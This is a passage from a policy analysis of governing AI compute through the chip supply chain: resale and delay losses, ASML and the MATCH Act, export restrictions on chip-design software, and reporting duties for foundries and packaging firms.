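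An upstream carbon tax relies on two principles, and each applies only partly to chips. The first is the physical fact that a ton of a given coal releases practically the same carbon whoever burns it and wherever, so an official at the mine can calculate the harm before it happens. An accelerator's speed is known when it leaves the factory, but its use is not fixed, and the same chip can be used to forecast weather and later to train a forbidden model.

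The second principle, from economics, is that who bears a tax does not depend on who pays it to the government. A tax on refineries raises the price of petrol, which gives drivers a reason to drive less. A tax on accelerators would also be passed on through prices, but it would fall equally on a hospital and a weapons laboratory. A ban or a duty to ask questions reaches buyers further down the chain only if somebody passes it on.

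Some oil becomes asphalt, which nobody burns, so Metcalf and Weisbach would exempt such products from the carbon tax or give a credit for them. Chip controls could work similarly, with a strict rule upstream and relief for buyers who prove a harmless use. But carbon in a road normally stays there, while a chip's owner can quickly change its use, so the owner would have to keep renewing the proof for as long as the chip worked.

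The comparison with carbon works much better for aims that depend only on the hardware. A government that wants to know how many accelerators exist, or to limit how many a country can import, doesn't need to know what they compute, so upstream collection suits these aims about as well as it suits carbon.

### Losses through resale

Rules that attach to a sale weaken as the chip changes hands. The following model is an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose that a chip is resold k times after its first sale, and that at each resale a share p of the chips goes to buyers outside the rule and never comes back. The share still within the rule at the end is

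(1 − p)^k

| Loss at each resale | 1 resale | 2 resales | 4 resales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 96% | 92% |
| 5% | 95% | 90% | 81% |
| 10% | 90% | 81% | 66% |

A loss of 5 percent at each resale removes nearly a fifth of the chips over four resales. If sellers shipped 5 million H100-equivalents in a year, about 930,000 would escape after four resales, compared with 250,000 after one. The regulator would have to hold the loss at each resale to about 1.3 percent to keep 95 percent of the chips through all four.

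The share of chips lost varies from one resale to another. A sale from Nvidia to Microsoft probably loses almost none, while a sale through an unknown trading company may lose the whole shipment, and known cases of diversion tend to involve such middlemen. The model also assumes that lost chips go to random buyers. In practice they go to people willing to pay extra to avoid questions, who are likely to be the people the rule was meant to stop. A 5 percent loss could be enough to supply all of them.

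A function built into the chip keeps working after resale unless an owner manages to disable it, but a duty to check customers binds later owners only if a contract or law extends it to them.

### Losses through delay

Hardware mandates lose coverage in a different way, because they reach only chips made after they take effect. Suppose, again purely as an illustration, that the installed base of AI computing power triples every year and that few chips retire. After t years, the share of the base that predates the mandate is

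1 / 3^t

If the installed base triples every year, old chips make up a third of it after one year, a ninth after two and a 27th after three. The share depends heavily on the growth rate. If the base doubled every nine months, in line with Epoch AI's estimates, about 16 percent would be old after two years. If growth slowed to 30 percent a year, the figure would be 59 percent, and the regulator would mostly be waiting for old chips to wear out.

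The calculation starts when compliant chips go on sale, which may be long after the law passes. If engineers need two years to design the function, the installed base in this model grows ninefold in the meantime, for example from 20 million H100-equivalents to 180 million, all without the function. Buyers who dislike the mandate would also have those two years to stock up.

A rule on cloud operators avoids this delay because it can cover every chip in a data centre from the day it takes effect, including chips made years earlier. This seems to me the best argument for starting downstream even when a hardware mandate is on the way.

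### Binding more than one layer

A rule at one layer leaves the other routes to computing power open. People who cannot buy accelerators can rent them from cloud companies, and people whom every cloud company refuses can try to buy them. Suppose sellers' checks miss one forbidden buyer in ten and cloud companies' checks miss three forbidden tenants in ten. With a rule on sellers alone, every forbidden buyer could rent. With both rules, 37 percent of those who tried both routes would still get through (1 − 0.9 × 0.7).

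A forbidden tenant is less likely to get through when two firms check it. The November 2026 rule makes exporters look into a data centre's customers, whom the operator also has to check. If the two firms' mistakes were independent, a forbidden tenant would fool both 3 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.3). Their mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because the exporter works largely from the operator's records and the same forged papers would deceive both.

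Different layers of the chain also hold different information, so their records complement each other. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international chip registry, in which producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer to a ledger that auditors could check. The ledger would show who holds the chips but not who uses them, since most AI developers rent. Customer checks by cloud operators would fill that gap. Controls at the two layers could also be combined in the chip itself. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes chips that slow down or stop unless someone renews a cryptographic licence. A designer would install the function once, and a regulator could later use it to act on information from downstream. This remains largely theoretical. Some proposals would require several independent jurisdictions to agree before anyone disabled a chip, but nobody has designed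 such an arrangement in detail.

Controls at both layers still leave gaps. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews proposals for cloud companies to secure systems, keep records, verify claims and enforce rules, and judges such control necessary but insufficient. It cites Alexander, who argues that capable models anyone can download have made these chokepoints partly obsolete, because people can run the models without a large cloud provider. This objection is stronger against rules on using finished models than against rules on training the largest ones, because that training still takes a big cluster.

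Combining layers of control costs money and can make it unclear who is responsible. An exporter, a server builder and a cloud operator may all ask one tenant for the same ownership papers, and the smallest firm will spend the largest share of its revenue on checking them. Each may also relax because the others are checking. When a forbidden tenant gets through, the exporter and the operator can blame each other, citing the operator's records or the exporter's approval.

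Governments can use contracts to make one firm responsible for the next firm in the chain. In *The New Gatekeepers*, Van Loo describes regulators who require companies to keep the right to inspect their business partners and to pressure or punish those who break the rules. This gives an agency with a small budget many more inspectors, but Van Loo warns that a badly designed version would create a large area of unaccountable authority. For example, a small cloud company that Nvidia cut off by mistake might have no official to appeal to.

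A narrower division of duties would avoid some of this. Each firm could answer only for facts it learns first-hand. The designer would report its first buyer, each reseller would report the next, and the operator would identify the tenant. If chips went missing, the last holder in the ledger would have to explain. The exporter would not have to investigate parties it doesn't deal with, but the system would rely on the honesty of small operators, who have the least to lose. The ledger would also need protection, because Sastry and colleagues expect spies to take a strong interest in any regulator that collects such records.

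## The maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines

ASML builds every EUV lithography machine on the market, so a regulator needs to control only one company, whatever share of the market it wants to cover. The Dutch government has used ASML's position since 2019 to keep the machines out of China. In principle, a government could also let a friendly foundry such as TSMC have machines only if it accepted rules about the AI chips it makes.

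### What the machine does

A lithography machine projects the image of a patterned plate, the mask, onto a silicon disc with a light-sensitive coating. The finest line it can print in one exposure has a width of roughly

width = k × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics gather, and k reflects the difficulty of the process, around 0.3 in advanced production. The best deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres and put water between lens and disc, a method known as immersion, which raises NA to 1.35. That gives lines of about 43 nanometres. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and with an NA of 0.33 the result is about 12. A plant that has only DUV machines can still make finer lines by exposing one layer several times with shifted patterns, but every extra pass takes machine time and adds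 errors.

Air and glass absorb EUV light, so ASML's machine works in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors. It makes the light by hitting droplets of molten tin with a laser about 50,000 times a second. Cymer, the light-source maker that ASML bought, is in San Diego. Zeiss polishes the mirrors in southern Germany, and another German company, Trumpf, builds the lasers.

### Which governments have a say

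The Netherlands has the most direct power, because ASML needs a Dutch licence to export the machines. The United States can claim jurisdiction because the machines contain American parts, software and technology. Germany supplies the mirrors and lasers, but this gives it limited power because goods of this kind mostly cross borders inside the European Union without an export licence. Berlin would probably need a new law to withhold the parts from a Dutch company.

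Japan has little control over EUV machines, but the Japanese company Nikon makes DUV immersion machines. A ban on EUV exports therefore requires restricting one company with the cooperation of one government, while a ban that also covers DUV immersion machines involves two companies and two governments. In 2023, Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment.

### Dutch refusals and Chinese orders

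In 2019, under heavy American pressure, the Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China at the last minute, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Washington had to ask because the machine contained too little American content for US law to cover it. Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, a partisan commentary, reports that Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the matter with Prime Minister Mark Rutte. The Dutch saw an American intelligence assessment, and the licence lapsed.

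Chinese chipmakers bought DUV machines instead. The Dutch extended their limits to top-end DUV models in 2023. In September 2024 they also took over from Washington the licensing of two other immersion models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, after updating their own controls. China's share of ASML's business rose steeply and then fell, on figures from Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* and from Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*:

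| Year | China's share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 15% | Equipment sales |
| 2024 | 40% | Equipment sales |
| 2025 | 29.1% | All net sales |
| 2026 (ASML's forecast) | about 20% | All net sales |

Net sales include servicing, so the fall after 2024 is probably somewhat smaller than it looks. The earlier surge followed the 2023 limits, when Chinese firms had good reason to stock up on whatever they could still buy. Hindustan Times cites an estimate that Chinese plants own at least 340 DUV machines, more than double the number at the end of 2023, so at least 170 arrived after the limits began.

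SMIC uses some of these machines to make Huawei's Ascend 950 AI processors. Industry insiders estimate that about 40 percent of the chips on each disc are usable, compared with the usual 80, so SMIC needs about twice as many discs per working chip. An analyst at the broker Bernstein thinks Chinese chipmakers cannot shrink their circuits any further with the tools they have. China has been denied EUV machines for seven years, which has made its AI chips scarcer and more expensive, but it can still make them, more slowly, with the machines that ASML could still sell.

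### The MATCH Act

American lawmakers want to close off that slower way as well. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), an April bill, would cover all DUV immersion machines and other tools that China and similar "countries of concern" cannot yet make well enough, or in volumes that meet 75 percent of their own demand. Its sponsors complain that allied firms provide tools and servicing that American firms are not allowed to sell, according to Senator Ricketts's office (2026).

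Under the bill, officials would list the equipment and plants concerned within 60 days of enactment. Within 150 days, they would have to certify for each allied supplier country either that it has adopted controls with the same practical effect, or that diplomacy has failed and further delay would materially undermine US national security. Officials could postpone this certification once, by up to 90 days. If they certify that diplomacy has failed, the Commerce Department would have to impose the controls itself on equipment from that country. An administration that disliked the act might have some room to stall, since the duty to impose controls begins only with that finding.

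The MATCH Act would give the United States control over far more foreign machines than it claimed in 2019. It would cover any item with any American content or with a chip presumed to be made with American technology, which would include nearly every modern machine. It would also ban servicing at Chinese plants that make advanced chips and at every plant of five named Chinese companies, including remote diagnosis, software updates, training and maintenance advice. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* treats the servicing clause as the critical part of the bill, and points out that no later president acting alone could undo the controls.

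The effects of a servicing ban are also the most disputed. Chipmakers rely on ASML's engineers to keep production running, so a ban would affect machines that China already owns. But a lithography veteran quoted in Hindustan Times expects that the machines would then pass to a Chinese toolmaker, which could hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that the restrictions would speed up China's own development. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House China committee, told a Dutch newspaper that Beijing will use the machines to build its own industry and push ASML out anyway. Chinese suppliers' share of tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to Bernstein. This rise doesn't settle the argument, because controls tightened in those years while Chinese purchases from ASML also soared.

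Most of the cost would fall outside the United States. Estimates of the service revenue ASML would lose are usually $1 billion to $1.5 billion, but IO+ reports that up to $9 billion in total Chinese sales could be at risk. China also adopted decrees in 2026 that threaten penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions, so ASML could be punished whether or not it complies. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, responded that "the US is not the boss of Veldhoven", the town where ASML has its headquarters. According to *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies’ expense*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that draws on Reuters, the EU's trade commissioner said that allies must agree on controls rather than impose them. Critics in the Netherlands note that Washington let Nvidia keep selling advanced chips to China in return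 for a quarter of the proceeds.

Congress had not decided whether to pass the MATCH Act by 3 December 2026. Negotiators were finishing the annual defence bill, and Ricketts's office expected it to include the act. That day, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed a slate of chip bills for the package, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports. Measures proposed for the defence bill can still be dropped late in negotiations, as the GAIN AI Act was the previous year. That act would have put American chip buyers first, and The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* reports that it was left out of the final text after Nvidia's chief executive met Donald Trump. The Dutch prime minister planned to raise the MATCH Act with Trump at the G20 summit on 14 and 15 December.

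### Using the machines to bind a foundry

All of these measures try to stop somebody from making chips. A government that used ASML for AI governance would want TSMC to keep making chips, but under certain conditions. It might want TSMC to report how many AI dies it makes for each customer, or to refuse designs that lack a required security function. The government would write these conditions into the export licence for a machine, and TSMC would accept them to get the machine. If TSMC broke a condition, the government would withdraw the licence, and ASML would have to stop supplying machines, parts and servicing.

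The Netherlands already has a legal way to set conditions on exports of EUV machines to Taiwan, because they require an export licence. It is less clear whether a condition about AI reporting would fit the security criteria that EU law sets for such licences.

No government appears to have imposed such a condition for the sake of AI governance. The closest is an exemption in the MATCH Act for plants in China that foreign companies already run. These plants could keep receiving equipment as long as a company based outside the countries of concern still owned and operated them. Access to machines would enforce this condition on the chipmaker, but its purpose is again to keep technology from Chinese firms.

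The threat works only if TSMC believes it. Suppose that obeying a condition costs the foundry L, that a cut-off would cost it D, and that the foundry thinks the government would carry out the threat with probability p. Obeying is then cheaper when

p × D > L

TSMC's foundry revenue is about $160 billion a year, so losing half a year's sales to a cut-off would cost it about $80 billion. If a reporting duty cost $80 million, TSMC should obey even if it saw only a one-in-a-thousand chance of a cut-off. For a condition that cost it $8 billion in lost orders, the chance would have to be one in ten. A chance that high is hard to believe, because stopping TSMC would also stop the supply of Nvidia's accelerators and many other chips that the threatening government's own economy needs. TSMC is also one of ASML's largest customers.

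A smaller threat, to delay the machines for TSMC's next plant and leave the existing ones alone, would be more believable. It would do less harm to everyone, and TSMC would still care because it needs new machines to expand and to move to finer circuits. But the Dutch government would hardly need ASML to impose conditions that TSMC could meet at little expense. Taiwan could require TSMC by law to report, and Washington has its own leverage over TSMC through American equipment and customers. Pressure through ASML would matter mainly if Taiwan refused, and the Dutch would then be using a company's exports to overrule a friendly government, which is what they accuse Washington of doing to them.

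### How long a plant could run without servicing

Nobody has a public answer for EUV, because no government has cut off a plant that uses it. A plant would probably decline gradually instead of stopping. As an illustration, suppose that each month a fixed share of the working machines develops a fault that only ASML can repair:

| Machines lost each month | Working after 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
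|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 94% | 89% |
| 5% | 86% | 74% | 54% |
| 10% | 73% | 53% | 28% |

If lithography limited the plant's production, output would fall about as fast as the number of working machines. Spare parts and parts taken from broken machines would slow the decline. Calibration or software problems could speed it up by affecting every machine at once. Without evidence on how quickly machines would stop working, a government could not know whether a servicing ban would hurt TSMC within weeks or only after a year.

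Even in the fast case, withholding a spare part from TSMC would reduce the number of new chips only months later, which is slow for AI governance, and it would not affect chips already in use. The loss would reach phone makers and hospitals as well as AI developers, since the same machines print processors for all of them. ASML cannot distinguish these uses for the government, because its engineers can tell how well a machine works but the foundry holds the designs and the customer list.

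A condition would cost ASML almost nothing as long as TSMC obeyed it, whereas a ban on sales to China costs ASML money every year. The Dutch might therefore accept a modest reporting condition more readily than the MATCH Act. They would still have to be willing to lose one of ASML's largest customers if TSMC refused, and TSMC would know they were reluctant to do that.

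## Vendors of chip design software and circuit designs

Vendors of chip design software are much closer to chip designs than ASML, whose engineers never see the designs that a foundry prints. The designer of a leading-edge chip works in these vendors' programs for a year or more before the foundry receives anything. A government could try to use the vendors to put a security function into every new accelerator. So far, the United States has instead restricted their sales, stopping the three largest from selling to China for a few weeks in 2025.

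### From a circuit description to a foundry's file

Engineers first describe a chip's intended behavior in a language similar to a programming language. Synthesis software turns the description into a network of logic gates. Place-and-route software then positions the gates and draws the wires between them, which takes dozens of attempts over two or three months.

Other programs check the result. Timing analysis calculates whether signals arrive on time at different temperatures and voltages. Physical verification checks that the layout follows the foundry's manufacturing rules, which number more than 25,000 at the 3-nanometre generation, and that it matches the intended circuit. The designer then sends the foundry a file with the finished geometry. The whole process takes 12 to 24 months on recent manufacturing technologies, according to *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026).

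A licensed circuit block covers one function, such as a processor core or a memory connection. Some vendors deliver a block as a circuit description that the buyer can read and change. Others deliver a finished layout for one foundry process, which is much harder to change.

### The vendors and their shares

The market shares here are TrendForce's forecast for 2025. The revenue and product figures come from Kundojjala and colleagues.

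| Vendor | Revenue in 2025 | Share of the market | A leading product, with its share of that step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence | $5.3 billion | 32% | Emulators, machines that imitate a chip before anyone makes it (55–60%) |
| Synopsys | $8 billion | 30% | Timing analysis (over 90%) |
| Siemens EDA | $2.2–2.5 billion (estimate) | 13% | Physical verification (over 85%) |

TrendForce's market shares for the three vendors add up to 75 percent, but Kundojjala and colleagues put the total above 85 percent. Their total includes licensed circuit designs and Ansys, a simulation company that Synopsys bought in July 2025. These inclusions may explain some of the gap. A regulator who wanted to cover 80 percent of the market would need more than three firms by TrendForce's estimate and three by the other.

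A rule covering a single design step would need to bind fewer vendors. TSMC, Samsung and Intel all require designs to pass Calibre, Siemens's physical verification program, so binding Siemens alone would cover at least 85 percent of physical verification. That share gives the step a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of at least 7,225, compared with the 2,030 that Akimitsu calculates for design software as a whole.

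Circuit blocks are a separate market, worth $8.5 billion in 2024, of which Arm, Synopsys, Cadence and Alphawave took 75 percent, according to Design & Reuse's *Design IP Market Increased by All-time-high* (2025). Vendors charge a licence fee for using a block and often a royalty on each chip that contains it. Synopsys took 32 percent of the licence fees in 2024 and Arm 30 percent, while Arm took 66.7 percent of the royalties, according to SemiWiki's *The AI Wave Drives New Changes in the Semiconductor IP Industry*.

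### One security block for every designer

Suppose a government wants every accelerator to contain a circuit that holds a secret key, so that the chip can prove its identity when a server checks its location. Security engineers would design the circuit once, and Arm, Synopsys or Cadence would license it, perhaps free of charge, to every company that designs accelerators. Smaller designers would save a lot of work, and inspectors would have one circuit to test instead of a dozen.

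The vendor can confirm which companies received the block and in which version. If it charges a royalty, it also learns how many chips each company reports making with it. It cannot confirm that the block is in a chip. It may not know whose chip it is, because contract designers such as Broadcom hold software licences on behalf of hyperscalers.

A designer can leave the block out or include it without connecting it. Synthesis software routinely deletes circuits whose outputs lead nowhere unless an engineer tells it to keep them, so it might remove a block that someone forgot to connect. To prevent this, the government could specify a block that the chip needs in order to run, such as one that releases the clock signal to the calculating units only after testing itself. A smuggler would find this block hard to bypass in a finished chip, but the designer could route the clock wiring around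 it.

### A check that fails without the block

A vendor could also program its software to reject any layout that lacks the block. This check fits best in physical verification, which every leading-edge design has to go through. The foundries write the rule files for their own processes, so they would have to add the new rule. The block would have to be supplied as a finished layout for each process, so that the software had a fixed pattern to look for. The check would add little time, because physical verification takes only about 5 percent of design time. But a designer who had left the block out until then might have to repeat months of placement and routing.

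The designer runs the check on its own computers, so Siemens learns the result only if the designer sends it. Nothing stops the designer from checking one file and sending the foundry another. A designer could also pass by placing an unconnected copy of the block in a corner of the chip. Today's programs would not catch this if the designer's own circuit also showed the block unconnected, because they only check that the layout matches that circuit. A stricter check would trace the wires from the block to the parts it controls, but someone would have to adapt it to each design, since an Nvidia GPU and a Google TPU have different parts in different arrangements.

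### A signed design file

A digital signature would prevent that swap. When a layout passes, the checking program computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with the vendor's secret key. The foundry recomputes the fingerprint from the file it receives and uses the vendor's public key to check that it matches the signed one. Changing a single wire changes the fingerprint, so a match means the foundry has the exact file that passed.

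The scheme depends on where the vendor keeps the signing key. If the key is inside the software on the designer's computers, a skilled designer might extract it and sign anything. If it stays on the vendor's servers, the designer must either upload the whole layout, one of its most valuable secrets, or send only the fingerprint, in which case the vendor has to trust the designer's claim that the file passed. The foundry receives the whole file anyway, so it could run Siemens's program itself and would need no signature. The vendor would then have little to do beyond supplying the program.

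Even a perfect signature would show only that the block is in the layout. The designer usually writes the chip's start-up software and sets its permanent switches after manufacture, and could use either to turn the block off. Somebody would have to test finished chips to find out whether the block is on.

### Whether anyone needs or has proposed this route

The largest designers can make such a circuit themselves. In 2022 AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced Caliptra, a shared open design for a circuit that proves a chip's identity and checks its start-up software. A government could require something similar from these few companies directly and let each decide how to build it. If every designer had to use one vendor's block, a single flaw in it would expose every accelerator. The vendors are also not independent of the companies they would be checking. Nvidia announced a $2 billion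 investment in Synopsys in December 2025, according to ABI Research.

It is unclear whether anyone has formally proposed delivering a mandated block through design software. The Chip Security Act would put the requirement on exported chips. BIS's November 2026 rule controls chip design through foundries and packaging companies, and *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) lists no change that puts a duty on software vendors.

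The technical idea dates back to at least 2020, when DARPA, the US military's research agency, chose a team led by Synopsys and including Arm for a programme called Automatic Implementation of Secure Silicon. The programme aimed to have design software add security circuits to chips automatically. It was meant for designers who wanted the protection and did not require anyone to use it.

### The 2025 restrictions on sales to China

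In April 2025 China suspended exports of rare earths and the magnets made from them, partly in retaliation for American tariffs. The two governments then reached a trade truce in Geneva, but the US government thought China's slow approval of rare-earth exports violated the spirit of the truce, according to Trivium China's *US lifts ban on EDA software sales to China* (2025).

On 23 May BIS told Cadence that it needed a licence to supply design software and related technology if any party to the deal was in China, or was a Chinese military user anywhere. TipRanks' *Cadence Design says engaging with BIS for clarification on EDA export license* quotes the company's filing, which gives BIS's reason as an unacceptable risk of military use. Synopsys received its letter on 29 May, and Siemens confirmed that BIS had contacted it too. Siemens is German, but its design software business is the former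 Mentor Graphics, an American company it bought in 2017.

BIS used "is informed" letters, which bind only the companies that receive them. It had normally used them to restrict sales to particular customers, and Kirkland's *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025) describes their use against a whole country as new. Because chip design software has three main vendors, the government could impose the restriction with three letters and without publishing a rule.

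The vendors obeyed quickly. Synopsys told its staff in China to stop sales and services and take no new orders, even for employees of global customers who worked at Chinese sites (Taipei Times, 2025). It also shut Chinese customers out of its support website (Taipei Times, 2025) and suspended its financial forecasts (Synopsys, 2025). Cadence kept its forecasts (Schnitger Corp, *US government tells vendors to stop selling EDA in China*, 2025). By mid-June Synopsys had resumed selling some hardware and circuit blocks but not its main programs (TrendForce, *Synopsys Reportedly Resumes Limited Sales in China*, 2025). Software already installed in China kept working, though the vendors could not send updates or fixes.

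The restrictions remained in place after talks in London in June. On 27 June China's commerce ministry announced a framework under which it would review export applications and the United States would cancel its measures. Synopsys received notice on 2 July that the restrictions no longer applied, and Cadence and Siemens also restored access. Oman Observer's *US lifts curbs for chip design software due to trade war truce* (2025) quotes a person familiar with the American discussions, who said that Washington had "escalated to de-escalate" to make China back off on rare earths. This is one anonymous source, but Liu's *US lifts chip design software curbs against China following London trade talks* also describes the restrictions as retaliation. The timing fits too, since the restrictions were lifted after the trade framework was announced, while the military risk had hardly changed since May.

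The restrictions ended too soon to show how much Chinese designers depend on the software. If all of them had three-year licences with evenly spread expiry dates, about 4 percent of Cadence's licences would have expired during the 40 days its restrictions lasted. A third would have expired after a year.

The episode shows that Washington can cut off new sales within days, and that Beijing could respond through a different layer of the supply chain, where China has a near-monopoly. A security mandate would need years of steady enforcement, but Chinese customers, and perhaps others, now have reason to expect that Washington will trade away rules on design software when it wants something else.

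Beijing has encouraged domestic alternatives. The Straits Times' *China steps up protection for chip designs in revised regulations* reports that new rules from October 2026 strengthen the protection of chip layouts. Synopsys's revenue in China, excluding Ansys, fell 22 percent in its 2025 financial year, and its management said customers it could not sell to were turning mostly to local suppliers. But Cadence's sales in China grew more than it had forecast that year, so the restrictions alone probably don't explain Synopsys's decline.

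### Copies, old licences and other tools

Software is easier to divert than a lithography machine because anyone can copy it. If someone removes a program's licence check, the vendor has no record of the copy and cannot withdraw it. Licensed copies can be diverted too. According to BIS, Cadence's Chinese subsidiary supplied design software, hardware or circuit designs to China's National University of Defense Technology 56 times between 2015 and 2020. The university was on the Entity List because of its work on supercomputers, and the subsidiary dealt with it under an alias. According to Paul Weiss' *US Software and Semiconductor Company Resolves Criminal and Civil Export Control Enforcement*, some of the technology went on to Phytium, a Chinese chip company linked to the university. Cadence pleaded guilty in July 2025 and agreed to pay about $140 million, of which BIS imposed $95 million.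 Employees knew who the customer was and supplied it anyway, so a vendor's customer checks work only if its sales staff are willing to carry them out.

Perpetual licences, which let customers keep using an old version of a program for years, are a smaller obstacle to controls than they used to be. Synopsys and Cadence now get 70 to 83 percent of their revenue from subscriptions and other time-limited arrangements, and subscribers lose access when they stop paying. Subscriptions would also help vendors introduce a new security check, because the fee includes new versions, but customers who still own old versions could keep designing without the check.

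Chinese vendors hold less than a tenth of their home market for chip design software, and Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens hold more than 70 percent, according to a digest attached to Caixin's *U.S. Lifts Export Ban on Chip Design Software to China* (2025). The Chinese vendors have gained share mainly in software for older processes. Open-source programs such as OpenROAD, which began as an American university project with military research funding, can produce a complete chip layout, but designers have used them mostly for older processes.

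A foundry can make controls on chip design software harder to evade. TSMC requires designs to pass checks in specific programs, and designers need its confidential design kit to work on its newest processes. Someone with pirated or Chinese software would therefore have trouble getting TSMC to make a leading-edge chip, but could take the design to a Chinese foundry.

### Reporting new designs

Vendors could help a government more by reporting on their customers than by enforcing controls. They record which customers use which programs, down to the individual engineer. A flagship AI chip needs 6 to 12 months of continuous emulation, and Cadence and Synopsys supply at least 90 percent of the emulators. If both had to report large new emulation projects, a regulator could learn of a new accelerator designer perhaps a year before its first chips arrived. The designer could not avoid the report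 by removing anything from the chip.

Phone and car companies use the same emulators, so the vendors would have to ask what each project was for, and contract designers would have to name their clients. Chip designers would object to sharing their plans with a government, particularly a foreign one. The reports would be most useful for spotting newcomers, because the regulator already knows about Nvidia and Google.

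## Leading-edge foundries and packaging plants

Unlike ASML and the software vendors, a foundry always receives the complete layout of the chips it makes. Very few foundries can make the processor dies for leading accelerators, so the United States already relies on them to keep those dies from Chinese companies, with mixed results.

### Who can make the dies, and who does

Outside China, only TSMC, Samsung and Intel make leading-edge chips. According to the *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) from TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to study them, Intel and Samsung both had 2-nanometre devices, the newest generation, on the market in the first quarter of 2026, while TSMC's first was not due until the third.

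Those devices were processors for laptops and phones, and AI dies are harder to make because they are much larger. If defects fall at random on the silicon, the share of dies without any defect is

share = e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of a die in square centimetres and D is the number of defects per square centimetre. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 90 percent of phone-sized dies of 1 square centimetre come out clean, but only 45 percent of AI dies of 8 square centimetres. With 0.3 defects, the figures are 74 and 9 percent. Designers rescue some faulty dies by switching off the damaged parts, but a process that is good enough for phones can still be hopeless for accelerators. LaPedus, in *TSMC Gains Foundry Share But Others Lose Ground*, called the yields of both Samsung and Intel questionable in late 2025.

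Customers have mostly stayed with TSMC. Its lines for the 5/4-nanometre and 3-nanometre generations were full in the second quarter of 2026, mainly because of AI chips, according to TrendForce. Samsung's share of foundry revenue fell from 6.5 to 5.9 percent that quarter (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026), although Samsung has won 2-nanometre orders from Tesla and others. Intel was not among the ten largest foundries. LaPedus mentions reports that Intel may have secured some work from Apple and Nvidia, but expects its foundry business to lose money for the foreseeable future.

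A rule that binds TSMC alone would cover most of the AI dies that foundries outside China make today. But it would give any customer TSMC refused a reason to try Samsung or Intel, so a regulator should bind all three from the start. That takes little extra work, since all three have friendly home governments and depend on American tools.

### Packaging involves more firms

TSMC's packaging technology dominates the joining of processor dies to memory, but many more companies package and test advanced chips. In January 2025, BIS listed 24 trusted packaging firms that already did this work and were headquartered outside China and other arms-embargoed countries. They included the foundries, the specialists ASE and Amkor, and smaller firms in South Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia and Brazil.

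The list probably overstates how many firms a rule on accelerator packaging would have to bind, because BIS did not separate firms that can join dies to stacks of memory from firms that only test or package simpler chips. But as outside specialists take on more of the advanced work, that number will rise toward the list's total. A rule on packaging alone would then have to bind perhaps ten or twenty firms to cover what a rule on three foundries covers.

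A regulator still needs to involve the packaging firms, because a foundry may sell unpackaged dies. The foundry then doesn't know how many dies go into each finished product, or whether there is memory beside them.

### What plants in Arizona change

TSMC makes chips in Arizona and is expanding there, Intel manufactures in several American states, and Samsung has plants in Texas. The US government does not need the foreign direct product rule to control chips made in these plants. American officials can inspect the plants, and courts can order the companies to hand over records. A company would also lose its American plants if it defied a judgment, which makes penalties on a foreign parent easier to enforce.

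TSMC's headquarters, engineers and most of its production remain in Taiwan, so the Arizona plants give the US government direct power over the company without reducing Taiwan's. A plant in Japan or Germany would give that country's government direct power only over what the plant produced.

American plants also create a gap in the existing controls, which apply only to exports. A die that TSMC makes in Arizona and delivers to an American designer for packaging in the United States needs no export licence because it never leaves the country. Sending the same die to Taiwan for packaging is an export. If Congress wanted every accelerator to contain a security function, it would have to pass a domestic law for the chips that stay in the country. That law would apply to more chips as production moves to Arizona.

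### What a foundry can check and what it cannot

A foundry knows its customer's name and address, the chosen manufacturing process, the chip's layout, and the number of wafers ordered. A government could ask the foundry to use this information in several ways.

A foundry could screen the designer before taking an order. Under the 2025 rule, foundries already have to fill in a vetting form for some customers. They must record whether the company is legitimate, whether it or any other party to the deal is on a US screening list, whether a freight forwarder is named as the final destination, and whether anyone seems to be overpaying. If an answer raises a concern that hasn't been resolved, the foundry must investigate before it proceeds.

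A foundry could search a chip's layout for a required circuit, such as the identity block that a software vendor might license to every designer, and refuse to make the chip if the circuit were missing. Like the software vendor, the foundry could not tell whether the designer would later switch the block off.

A foundry could count the dies it supplies. A 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 65 dies of 800 square millimetres, after allowing for waste at the edge. If a designer ordered 10,000 wafers and 60 percent of the dies worked, the foundry would know it had supplied about 390,000 working dies. But it could not check a designer's later claim that 100,000 of them broke in packaging.

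A foundry could report orders to the government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Reporting requirements for “front-end fabricators” producing “applicable advanced logic integrated circuits”* (2025) requires this for customers that BIS has not yet vetted itself. Every quarter, the foundry must report the designer's details, the products and the quantity sold. In a more direct use of the argument from concentration than most official documents make, BIS explained that it put this duty on foundries because only a few of them can make these chips, while the designers and packaging firms they deal with are far more numerous.

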